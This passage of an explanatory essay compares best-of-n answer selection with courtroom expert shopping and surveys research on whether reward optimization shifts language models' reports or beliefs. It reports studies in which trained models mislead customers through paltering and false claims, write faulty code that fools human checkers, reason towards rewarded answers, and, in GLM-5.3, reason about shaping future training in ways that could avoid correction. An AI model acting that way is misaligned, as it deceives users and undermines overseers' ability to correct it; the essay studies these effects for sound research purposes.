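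*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect differences. It proves that a judge that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate judge. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

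### From new procedures to insincere ones

These experiments show that training can build procedures that the initial model almost never carried out in full. None of them tested honesty, so they don't show that training builds dishonest procedures.

The rewrite grammar's judge checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn full reward. GRPO nevertheless kept invalid steps rare, because they were more common in failures than in successes. If a judge that favours the supplement company scored answers that misreport the model's belief higher than sincere ones, misreporting would be more common in successes, and training would favour it. Models can already argue for a given conclusion and leave out inconvenient facts. Experiments would have to measure both answers and beliefs to show whether training turns these abilities into a lasting habit,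 and whether the model's beliefs change along with its answers.

Even a judge that rewards only good choices can weaken the connection between what a model does and how likely it considers something to be. In the puzzle world, when a lock had a 5 percent chance of having changed, the correct probability that it had changed rose to 57 percent after the key failed twice. The initial models chose the hammer 56 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning they chose it 77 percent of the time, because switching was the better bet. Estimating the models' credence from how often they chose the hammer would therefore have given a figure within a point of the correct probability before training and 20 points too high afterwards, although the judge had never rewarded a false statement.

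## Whether beliefs or reports move under repeated optimization

Gelbach's soil scientists work the same way whoever hires them, but in one experiment, real experts' opinions moved towards whichever side they thought was paying them, even though no lawyer had picked them for their views. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect on a language model. Researchers can examine a model more closely than an expert because they can ask it the same question in a hundred new conversations and inspect its activations.

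### The same files for both sides

In real cases, prosecution experts tend to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than defence experts do, even when both use the same scoring instrument. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible explanations. Lawyers may choose experts whose existing attitudes suit their side (a selection effect), or experts may come to favour a side once it hires them (an allegiance effect). Researchers cannot separate the two effects using court records.

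Suppose honest experts' scores for an offender follow a normal distribution, and each side consults two experts and calls the one whose score helps its case more. The higher of two random scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower is 0.56 below it. The two sides' testimony will then differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, even though no expert favored either side.

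In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues removed selection by randomly assigning each expert to a supposed side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with the experts, posing as a prosecutor for half of them and as defence counsel for the rest. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

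The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random prosecution expert would then score the offender higher than a random defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. On a psychopathy checklist, the prosecution experts' average scores were about three points higher for all three main files. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs, while ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent.

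The 0.85 gap is smaller than the 1.13 gap that light shopping among honest experts would produce, so the size of a gap in court is weak evidence of its cause. But nobody shopped for experts in the experiment, so human experts violate the third assumption of Gelbach's model, that consulting them leaves them unchanged.

The experiment recorded the experts' scores, which are reports, and did not directly measure their beliefs. Many of the experts were probably sincere. In follow-up surveys, they knew about allegiance in general but often had a "blind spot" about their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie as noting that some experts showed no biased scoring.

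Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly across the three groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier study that tried to induce allegiance with letters from the two sides and failed.

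Murrie's experts responded to what the lawyer told them that day, and nobody tested whether the bias would carry over to their next case. That makes the effect more like the supplement company's wording, which gets a model to say yes without changing its weights, than like drift, which would persist after the company had gone. Otzipka and Volbert cite field research in which experts' use of a risk instrument varied with the side that usually hired them. This could be a lasting change in the experts or selection again.

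### What can move in a model

Suppose the supplement company trains a model with a judge that favours "yes" answers. Before training, the model's credence that a certain study supports the company's claim is 0.2. After training, it always tells customers "yes".

If a researcher asks a neutral question in a new conversation, the model may still give a probability of 0.2, in which case only its reports have changed. It may instead give 0.9, in which case its belief has changed too and its yes is sincere, even though the study is no better than before. Or the model may start each conversation at 0.2 and then reason toward a predetermined yes, overemphasizing the study's one good result and downplaying its small sample, so that its final answer agrees with its reasoning.

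If repeated optimization has changed only a model's reports, the model still contains the better estimate, and another question may bring it out. If the belief has changed, the better estimate may be gone. If the reasoning has become biased toward yes, asking the model to explain its answer will produce an explanation that supports the yes.

### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested what happens to reports in a simulated online shop. A language model advised a customer who was choosing among three products and wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED television screen. The customer could see only the prices, while the model could also see a description of each product. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the description of the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or omitted this information. They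 varied the cheapest product's description because a customer would most want that product to have the feature, which gives the model a reason to offer false encouragement.

One study compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that trained them for immediate customer satisfaction. A stronger model classified what each answer claimed about a product feature. When the Llama 3 model had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed in 20.9 percent of cases before training, and 84.5 percent afterwards, that the product had it. When the model had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The training achieved its aim, with more than 80 percent of answers now receiving the top satisfaction rating.

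The trained model sometimes misled customers without stating a plain falsehood. In one example, a customer asks which of three televisions has an OLED screen. The untrained Llama 2 model answers that two descriptions don't mention the screen type and that the third television isn't OLED. The trained model suggests that the first two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which sounds like an OLED screen but doesn't claim that either television has one. Liang and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of misleading language harmed customers' choices. After training, the harm associated with paltering, or misleading with true statements, nearly doubled, and paltering became the most damaging kind.

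The researchers also tested whether beliefs had moved, estimating them from the probabilities of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the feature. The Bullshit Index, which is higher when a model's claims follow its beliefs less closely, rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Training raised the rate of positive claims most where the model's belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

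This is good evidence that reports moved further than beliefs, but the multiple-choice answer is itself a report, so the conclusion depends on training not having affected it much. Also, when the product lacked the feature, that fact was in the prompt, and a model that has just read "LED" doesn't need to remember anything to know that the screen isn't OLED. Beliefs stored in the weights, such as what the model knows about sleep research, might be easier to shift.

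### Eight draws from the untrained model

The rise from 20.9 to 84.5 percent looks like something only training could do. But suppose the shop had left the model alone and used best-of-n with a judge that always prefers the positive claim. If every scenario had the average rate, the chance of a false claim when the feature is unknown would be

1 − 0.791⁸ = 84.7 percent with eight draws,

and when the feature is absent it would be

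1 − 0.882⁹ = 67.7 percent with nine.

The same calculation works for the older Llama 2 model with six draws.

| Model and what it knew | Positive claims before training | After training | Calculated for best-of-n from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 84.7% (n = 8) |
| Llama 3, feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 67.7% (n = 9) |
| Llama 2, feature unknown | 22.3% | 79.1% | 78.0% (n = 6) |
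| Llama 2, feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% (n = 6) |

The match is less close when the product does have the feature. Best-of-8 would then return a positive claim almost every time, whereas the trained Llama 3 model did so in 97.8 percent of cases.

Real scenarios differ in how often the model makes the false claim, which raises the n required. Suppose the untrained model makes it 40 percent of the time in half the scenarios and 1.8 percent of the time in the other half. The average is still 20.9 percent, but the selector would soon find the false claim in nearly all of the first half and need many more draws to find it in the second. Reaching 84.5 percent overall would take about 65 draws. Equal rates give the smallest possible n, so eight or nine is a lower limit. Liang and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and calculating the actual figure would require the rates for individual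 scenarios.

However, even 65 draws is practical. Customers who saw only the final answers could not tell whether the shop used a trained model or an untrained one with a selector. The increase in the Bullshit Index does not distinguish the two either, since selection alone raised the index from 0.4 to 0.88 in the supplement example.

### Telling selection from drift

A researcher can tell them apart with access to the model without the selector. The researcher can then draw a single answer, try prompts that no judge ever scored, and measure beliefs with a method that doesn't depend on the answers the judge rewarded.

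| Measurement | Selection only | Reports drift | Beliefs drift too |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in single draws | Unchanged | More common | More common |
| False claims in single draws on new kinds of prompt | Unchanged | More common if the change transfers | More common if the change transfers |
| Credence on a neutral question in a new conversation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| A probe of the activations for the disputed statement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |

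A careful test would use several of these together. A model that has learned to say yes to everything may also say yes to the neutral question, which would look like a change of belief, though the probe result might not match the answer. Detecting distorted reasoning also requires comparing the model's credence before and after it reasons.

Liang and colleagues' results pass the first of these tests. They took the answers straight from the trained models, so the rise in false claims is drift in the reports. They also tried the Llama 3 model on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and dating coaches. Four kinds of misleading language, including paltering and unsupported claims, rose there by about 8 to 10 percent. Paltering rose much more in the shopping scenarios, by 57.8 percent, but a selector that worked only on shopping answers would have had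 no effect on the other scenarios.

The best-of-n calculation is still useful for understanding the drift, because the untrained models already made these false claims in 12 to 22 percent of draws. Training made an occasional misreport the usual answer and didn't have to teach the models a new kind of falsehood. In the courtroom version, the client has an expert who used to say yes one time in five and now says it nearly always, rather than having found the one expert in five who would say yes.

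### Earlier work with human judges

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an older paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), seems to offer the direct comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning that the shopping experiment lacks. They used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 as the judge for both methods and measured several kinds of sycophancy. One was mimicry, in which a user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the mistake. In their tests of finished chatbots, they used only poems whose real author the model could name when asked directly, so a repeated mistake was a report that conflicted with an answer the model gave elsewhere.

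Mimicry became less common under best-of-n with up to 32 draws and more common during reinforcement learning. Both used the same judge but started from different policies, since best-of-n sampled from a version of Claude 1.3 and the training run was the one that produced Claude 2. The effect of selection on a trait depends on how the trait correlates with high scores among a particular model's answers, so two models could move in opposite directions under the same judge even if training did nothing except reweight answers. The results therefore do not show that training teaches a sycophancy that selection removes. Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and attribute part of it to earlier stages of training.

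In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to check the results, with up to three minutes for a passage and ten for a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent for reading, under one of the two reward models used for that task, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent for programs.

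The programming judge rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the task. The people checking the programs wrote their own tests, which the model never saw in training. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. Training against one weak judge had therefore produced answers that fooled a different evaluator, which goes beyond exploiting the quirks of a single reward model.

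Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers to judge their output. Accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. The misleading errors are therefore much more likely to come from the flawed judge than from reinforcement learning in general.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and Wen and colleagues' models were also very small. The studies show that human approval can reward misleading answers, but neither tracked a model's beliefs during training.

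### Whether the beliefs stay put

Du and colleagues compared the activations of ordinary models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the Llama and Mistral models they tested, the direction that separates true statements from false ones changed little. When applied to the final Llama model, a probe built on the initial model and one built on the final model differed in accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements.

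The direction also still affected the answers. Adding it to the activations pushes a model from calling a statement false towards calling it true, and subtracting it does the opposite. The initial model's direction changed the final Llama model's answers almost exactly as much as the final model's own direction did.

Post-training also seems to leave facts stored in the same places. To locate them, Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement about a city and its country and on a false one, copied activations from the first run into the second run, one location at a time, and checked where this pushed the answer from false to true. The resulting maps for the initial and post-trained Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations copied from the initial model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had apparently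 added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

The method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues did the same analysis for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and found that the refusal direction did change. Adding the final model's refusal direction to the final model made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the initial model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent of them.

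A statement's position along a direction can change even when the direction stays the same, so these results do not show that training changes what models say but leaves their beliefs alone. The initial model's probe correctly sorted 81 percent of the statements about cities when applied to the initial model and 96 percent when applied to the final one. The direction was almost the same in both models, but many statements gave a clearer or more accurate reading in the final one. Training that rewarded a false claim could similarly move that one claim along an unchanged direction.

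Du and colleagues studied normal post-training, using short statements with undisputed answers. They didn't test rewards for falsehood either. A judge that favoured the supplement company would repeatedly push the model's answer to a single debatable question in the company's favour, and these results don't show what the model would come to represent as true.

The historical-figure experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. They trained models to speak as people who held false beliefs and found that the probe scores for those beliefs barely moved. But the models learned by imitating a few hundred answers, with no judge and no repeated rounds. It would be useful to run the same probes on Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants.

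Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a model trained by reinforcement learning. The method had been nearly perfect at identifying the flawed code of a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs in response to a trigger. On the flawed programs of Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have learned a style of programming whose errors are hard to spot, with no internal distinction between its good programs and its bad ones. In that case its reports would have been sincere but misleading. The probe may instead have looked for the wrong thing, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model made no such distinction.

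### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so training can change the reasoning as well as the answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this in a small Llama model, using a training procedure that starts out very close to expert shopping. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers, scored them, and trained the model to favour the best over the worst. They did this for ten rounds, drawing new answers from the updated model each time. The preferred answer in the first round is the one best-of-16 would return, but by the tenth round the answers come from a model that nine rounds of selection have already changed.

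Researchers trained separate copies of a model for five tendencies: complying with harmful requests, choosing risky options, choosing safe ones, preferring a small payment now, and preferring a larger one later. They then tested each copy on about 60 new prompts, adding a list of principles that contradicted the tendency it had learned. For example, a copy trained to choose safe options was given a principle saying it should favour risk.

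As training went on, the copies followed the principles less, and their motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. Howe and Carroll take this term from psychology, where it means reasoning towards a conclusion someone already wants by playing up the arguments for it and playing down those against. One model trained to comply with harmful requests concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

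The models trained on risk and safety began as the same model and faced the same kind of choices, but were rewarded for opposite ones. After training, the safety-trained model found reasons for safety even when its instructions favoured risk, and the risk-trained model did the reverse. Their arguments followed the earlier rewards more closely than the instructions. In this respect, the models seem similar to two experts who read the same file for opposite sides.

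A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the examples. The two ratings were identical for 27 and within one point for 46, so the increase probably isn't an accident of the scoring. In four of the five settings, the prompt told the model to state what it thought was the right response before going through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried simply telling the models to follow the principles. Motivated reasoning usually increased then too, though less smoothly.

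Otzipka and Volbert's mock experts chose different evidence depending on their employer, but their conclusions did not shift. The Llama copies changed their conclusions and arranged the evidence to fit. This is worse for someone trying to judge sincerity, because the argument makes the conclusion look better founded than it is.

But motivated reasoning isn't necessarily insincere. Howe and Carroll point out that a written chain of reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still be motivated. They did not measure beliefs, and most of their questions concerned preferences between options, so there was often no fact for the model to misrepresent. If a probe showed that the model's credence in the rewarded answer started low and stayed low, the model would be justifying a report it didn't believe, whereas if the credence rose during the reasoning, the model would have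 convinced itself.

### Answers that take later training into account

In all the experiments so far, the judge's scores shape the model, but the model doesn't reason about that process. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a different pattern in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which they noticed at the safety lab Apollo Research while reading transcripts of routine tests. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for training, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers had not prompted it to think about training, and some of the test environments didn't mention training.

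They call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted it to have. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, avoid correction and act on those goals later. The transcripts came from evaluations in which the model apparently believed it was in training, so they don't show that such reasoning affected GLM-5.3's actual training.

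Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. There is some independent evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking. OpenAI reported that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one of its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what its environment rewarded that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

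Reasoning of this kind could make a model's reports differ from its beliefs during training. Suppose a model believes one answer but expects the judge to reward another. It might reason that reporting its belief would earn a low score, and that training would then make it less honest. It therefore gives the other answer to protect its honesty.

A researcher who took that answer as a measure of the model's beliefs would be mistaken. The model's written argument might not have caused the answer either, since optimization for reward could produce the same answer on its own.

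The closest, though inexact, parallel in expert shopping would be an expert who shades her opinion today so that the court will keep appointing people with her principles. A model can't do this under best-of-n because its answers don't affect its weights. It could reason this way only if it misunderstood its situation, as GLM-5.3 may have done in its tests.

### When the judge rewards honesty

Drift can also go in the right direction. When Wen and colleagues used the true answers as the judge, the same training method made the models more accurate and less misleading. Liang and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing when the judge gives its score. A customer who rates the shopping assistant straight after the conversation is guessing how the purchase will turn out, which rewards the assistant for raising hopes. When the researchers simulated the outcome before asking for the rating,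 the misleading behaviour fell sharply.

Sharma and colleagues improved their judge with even less effort. They put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, and had the same preference model score the result. Best-of-n with this version chose consistently less sycophantic answers. It was still far from perfect in a harder test with 4,096 draws from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, the standard judge selected a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time, and even an ideal judge did so about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets of draws contained no truthful answer. Training is less limited by this because it can make truthful answers more common in the next round.

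Developers now train for honesty directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic made honesty a core training objective and that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The objective covers calibration and misleading framing as well as false statements. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honesty training.

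Gains of this kind may not last from one version to the next. Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also made up slightly more facts. This could happen if the model knew more but also answered more often when unsure, which would make its reports a poorer guide to how much it knows.

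## Disclosing n and the rejected samples to evaluators

Several legal writers have proposed removing some of the protection from disclosure that US procedure gives to experts who don't testify, so that the court learns how many experts a party consulted or what they all concluded. This remedy looks easy to apply to best-of-n sampling because the software has already generated every rejected answer. How much it helps depends on what the operator discloses and whether the samples make the same mistakes.

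### Counting the experts

Judge Richard Posner proposed requiring lawyers who call an expert to name every expert they approached before choosing that one. He thought that if one side called the only expert it had hired and the other side called its twentieth, the jury could reasonably infer that the second side had the weaker case.

Under Robertson's proposal, a litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary picks a qualified expert who doesn't know which side is asking. A litigant who dislikes the opinion can keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. But anyone who uses a blinded opinion in court must also disclose every other blinded opinion they obtained on the same question. Robertson argued that this would generally deter litigants from asking again after an unfavourable opinion, because the second expert would probably be against them too, and even a favourable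 second opinion would not be very persuasive next to the first.

Gelbach replied that two conflicting results can still favour one side. Suppose a soil test wrongly finds contamination in 5 percent of clean samples and misses real contamination 20 percent of the time. A plaintiff's first test is negative and the second is positive. The probability of those two results is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, if the soil is clean, and 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, if it is contaminated. A court that began with a probability of 0.5 that the soil was clean should now put it at

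0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.16) = 0.23.

The probability of contamination has risen to 0.77 because this test misses contamination four times as often as it gives a false positive. A plaintiff with a bad first result might therefore pay for a second test even if the court will hear about both results.

Robertson's point that the first result predicts the second still matters. After one negative test, the probability of contamination is 17 percent, and a second test has only an 18 percent chance of coming out positive. Whether the second test is worth running depends on the stakes. Robertson also doubts that many cases work like this, since nobody has measured how often doctors wrongly call a colleague negligent or wrongly clear one. But he and Gelbach agree that repeat consultation does not mislead a court that sees all the results.

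Gelbach therefore expects disclosure to reduce expert shopping without ending it. To end it, courts would also have to exclude testimony from every expert after the first, which they could do only if parties disclosed whom they had consulted. He isn't sure that excluding this testimony would be an improvement. Extra opinions cost money, but a court that knows about all of them can usually decide more accurately. A party may also have an innocent reason to hire a second expert, such as the first one writing a poor report or explaining things badly. Gelbach suggests that courts could presume shopping when a party has hired several experts and let the party show otherwise.

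Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality*, a practising lawyer's attack on these proposals, takes the objection further. Lawyers interview many candidates to check their availability, conflicts of interest and ability to withstand questioning. Holding the number of interviews against them would punish careful lawyers and push others towards experts whose loyalty is already certain. The number of experts who disagree is also a poor guide to the truth. Einstein said of the pamphlet "100 Authors against Einstein" that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough. Yet Schachtman Law accepts that in the soil case the parties should disclose all their test data, whoever ran the tests.

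Rejected samples are more like test data than like experts turned down after an interview. A lawyer might interview a second expert because the first had a conflict of interest, but that isn't a reason to draw a second sample. The selector also usually fixes n before the first draw, so a large n isn't evidence of a weak case in the way that Posner's twenty experts might be.

### Eight samples

Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each sample supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the samples are independent. The judge returns a supporting answer whenever there is one.

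An evaluator who reads one supporting answer and takes it at face value will put the probability of the claim at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

The prior of 0.5 cancels out. If the evaluator knows that the judge chose this answer from eight, the evidence is only that at least one of the eight supported the claim. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2⁸, or 0.999997, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.832, if it is false. The result is

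0.999997 / (0.999997 + 0.832) = 0.55.

Now suppose the evaluator also sees the other seven answers and finds that only three of the eight supported the claim. There are 56 ways to choose which three, so the probability of this split is 56 × 0.8³ × 0.2⁵, or 0.0092, if the claim is true, and 56 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁵, or 0.1468, if it is false. That gives

0.0092 / (0.0092 + 0.1468) = 0.06.

Learning the count moved the evaluator from 0.80 to 0.55, almost back to where she started. Learning the contents then moved her to 0.06, because most of the evidence was against the claim. If six of the eight had supported it, the count would still have moved her to 0.55, but the contents would then have moved her up to 0.996.

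Evaluators can learn much more from a litigant's count, because litigants often stop at the first helpful expert. If the selector had drawn answers one at a time and stopped at the first supporting one, a count of eight would mean that the first seven were unfavourable, and the probability of the claim would be 0.0002. When the selector always draws eight, evaluators learn nothing from the count about the other seven answers.

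The evaluator's accuracy also differs, assuming she always chooses the more probable conclusion and guesses when the samples are tied.

| What the evaluator sees | How often she is right |
|---|---|
| The selected answer, with or without the count | 58% |
| One answer drawn at random | 80% |
| All eight answers | 97% |

Disclosing the count corrects her confidence but doesn't improve her choice here. It would still keep her from acting on a claim if she needed to be, say, 75 percent sure. A rule like Gelbach's exclusion, which would admit only the first sample, does better than disclosing the count in this example. But it would lose the benefit of selection when the judge is good at finding the truth.

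### How far knowing the count can help

The count can be more useful when the selected evidence is a number than when it is a yes-or-no answer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random measurement with one who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. Each measurement is the true value plus noise.

If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of eight measurements is on average 1.42 too high, but the evaluator can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.61, so the corrected measurement is more precise than a single random one. If the noise is exponential, extreme high values are more common, and the highest of eight is less precise than a single measurement, with a standard deviation 1.24 times as large. A reward model's scores might follow either pattern.

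In theory, disclosing the count can also push the operator into disclosing the contents. Suppose the evaluator knows there were eight samples, and the operator can prove the answer in each but shows only one yes. A sceptical evaluator will assume the other seven were noes and give the claim a probability of 0.0002. Any operator with more than one yes would therefore rather show them all, so only an operator with exactly one yes has no reason to show more. Economists call this unravelling, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that it happens in their model when the party holding the data cannot commit to withholding some of it.

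Unravelling depends on sceptical evaluators, and real people are not sceptical enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students. In each round, a sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and received some lettered balls from it. In one version, the sender could show a single ball to a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, but they couldn't fake a ball. The best letter, A, was on 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent in a yellow one. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

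When the sender had only one ball, receivers who saw an A gave an average probability of 0.82, matching Bayes's rule. When the sender could choose from 50 balls, receivers still gave 0.64. Fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99 percent of the time, so if every sender showed their best ball, the right answer would be about 0.50. Some senders were more honest, so an A carried some information. Even allowing for this, the receivers' estimates were on average 10 percentage points too high.

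The honest senders were a minority who avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, although this cost them money. Largely because of them, someone who interpreted the senders' choices perfectly could have made estimates that correlated with the urn's colour at 0.38, compared with a predicted 0.06 if all senders had maximized their earnings. A selector that always returns the top-scoring answer acts like those earnings-maximizing senders. People who know n but read a best-of-n answer with the receivers' partial scepticism could therefore make larger errors than the receivers did.

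Showing more evidence helped only when the sender had few balls to choose from. With ten balls, letting the sender show three instead of one increased the correlation between the receivers' estimates and the colour from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, it didn't help, because a sender could easily find three good ones. Giving an evaluator the judge's top three answers out of 50 would have the same weakness.

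An opposing side may be able to compensate for an audience's naivety. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information if both sides choose to produce evidence. A developer could add an opposing side to best-of-n with a second selector that picks the best answer against the claim. But in the eight-sample example, both selectors would find a suitable answer 83 percent of the time, whether the claim was true or false. The evaluator would still need to know how many samples supported each side.

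### Samples that share an error

The eight-sample calculation treats each answer as a separate reading of the world, but samples from one model can share its errors.

Suppose instead that on 87.5 percent of questions each sample has a 90 percent chance of giving the right answer, and on the rest it has a 90 percent chance of giving the wrong one. A single sample is still right 80 percent of the time, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80. But the eight samples now tend to be right or wrong together.

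If three samples support the claim and five oppose it, the split is 9⁵/9³, or 81, times as likely when the model leans against the claim as when it leans towards it. The relative probability of the split is therefore 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 81, or 11, if the claim is true, and 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 81, or 71, if it is false. The probability that the claim is true is then 11/(11 + 71), or 0.13, more than twice the earlier figure.

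| What the evaluator knows | Independent samples | Samples with a shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample supports the claim | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The judge chose a supporting answer from eight | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Three of the eight supported the claim | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| All eight supported the claim | 0.99998 | 0.875 |

The probability now stays between 0.125 and 0.875, however many samples the evaluator reads. More samples make it clearer which answer the model tends to give, but that answer is wrong on one question in eight. Rejected samples therefore show how consistently the model gives an answer. To estimate how likely that answer is to be correct, the evaluator also needs the model's accuracy on similar questions, which no log of this one question contains.

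Shared error is less of a problem when the samples contain something the evaluator can check. In the supplier dispute, 98 percent of the model's answers mention the damaging email. If the judge returns an answer that omits it, the evaluator can learn of the email from almost any rejected sample and look for it in the file. She doesn't need the samples to be independent, or most of them to agree, to confirm that the email exists.

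When an answer can be checked, the number of samples with a different answer can also be irrelevant. Telling the evaluator that a proof checker accepted only one attempt in sixteen might make her doubt a proof that she should accept.

### What to show someone with little time

Few evaluators will read 64 answers. A short summary could give the share of samples that agree with the returned answer, along with the strongest answer that disagrees, so that evaluators have something to check. If the samples are independent and the claim is yes-or-no, the share preserves all the information the votes contain about the claim.

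Farina and colleagues discuss compressed disclosure of this kind for cases where attention is scarce, citing nutrition labels and bond ratings. They warn that compression loses information and that someone has to be able to verify the result. For best-of-n, somebody must decide which answers count as agreeing. A sample that says a supplement helps older adults but not younger ones could be counted either as agreeing or as disagreeing, so an operator who sorts the samples can improve the share somewhat by choosing how to count such answers.

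It also matters which dissenting answer the operator discloses. If the operator uses the one the original judge scores highest, and that judge rewards confident support for the product, it will probably be the mildest objection. A separate judge that selects the best objection would be better. Drawing a dissenting answer at random is simpler and harder to manipulate, though it might produce a weak one.

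The full set can still be available to someone with more time. Gelbach suggests that courts could let lawyers use the reports of uncalled experts in cross-examination, after a judge has privately reviewed them and removed confidential material that isn't relevant to the expert shopping. Similarly, an operator could publish the summary and give an auditor the complete log.

### Letting software use every sample

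Software can also combine the samples so that the evaluator doesn't have to. The simplest method is to take a majority vote and ignore the judge. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with best-of-n for questions with a definite final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option.

Their starting point is that best-of-n is unreliable when the judge is imperfect. On one mathematics question, a small Qwen model was right in 30 percent of single draws. Best-of-n did better, but its success rate stayed below 80 percent even with large n. A wrong answer sometimes got the top score, although best-of-n still returned the right answer more often than any other.

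Majority-of-the-Bests tries to find that most common result. It draws n answers and scores them once. It then picks a smaller number m of them at random, with repeats allowed, and records the final answer of the one that scores highest. After doing this thousands of times, it returns the final answer it recorded most often. The repetition takes little compute because it reuses the existing answers and scores.

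The smaller groups reduce the influence of one lucky score. With 64 answers and groups of eight, the top-scoring answer appears in only 12 percent of the groups. If it is an isolated mistake, it loses to any final answer that wins more groups. With groups of 64, it would appear in about 63 percent of them and win all of those, so the method would give the same result as best-of-n. With groups of one, the method becomes a plain majority vote. Rakhsha and colleagues tested five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models, and their method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations.

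Taking the most common answer from many best-of-n runs works only when best-of-n returns the right answer more often than any other. If it returns the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the most common answer will almost certainly be wrong.

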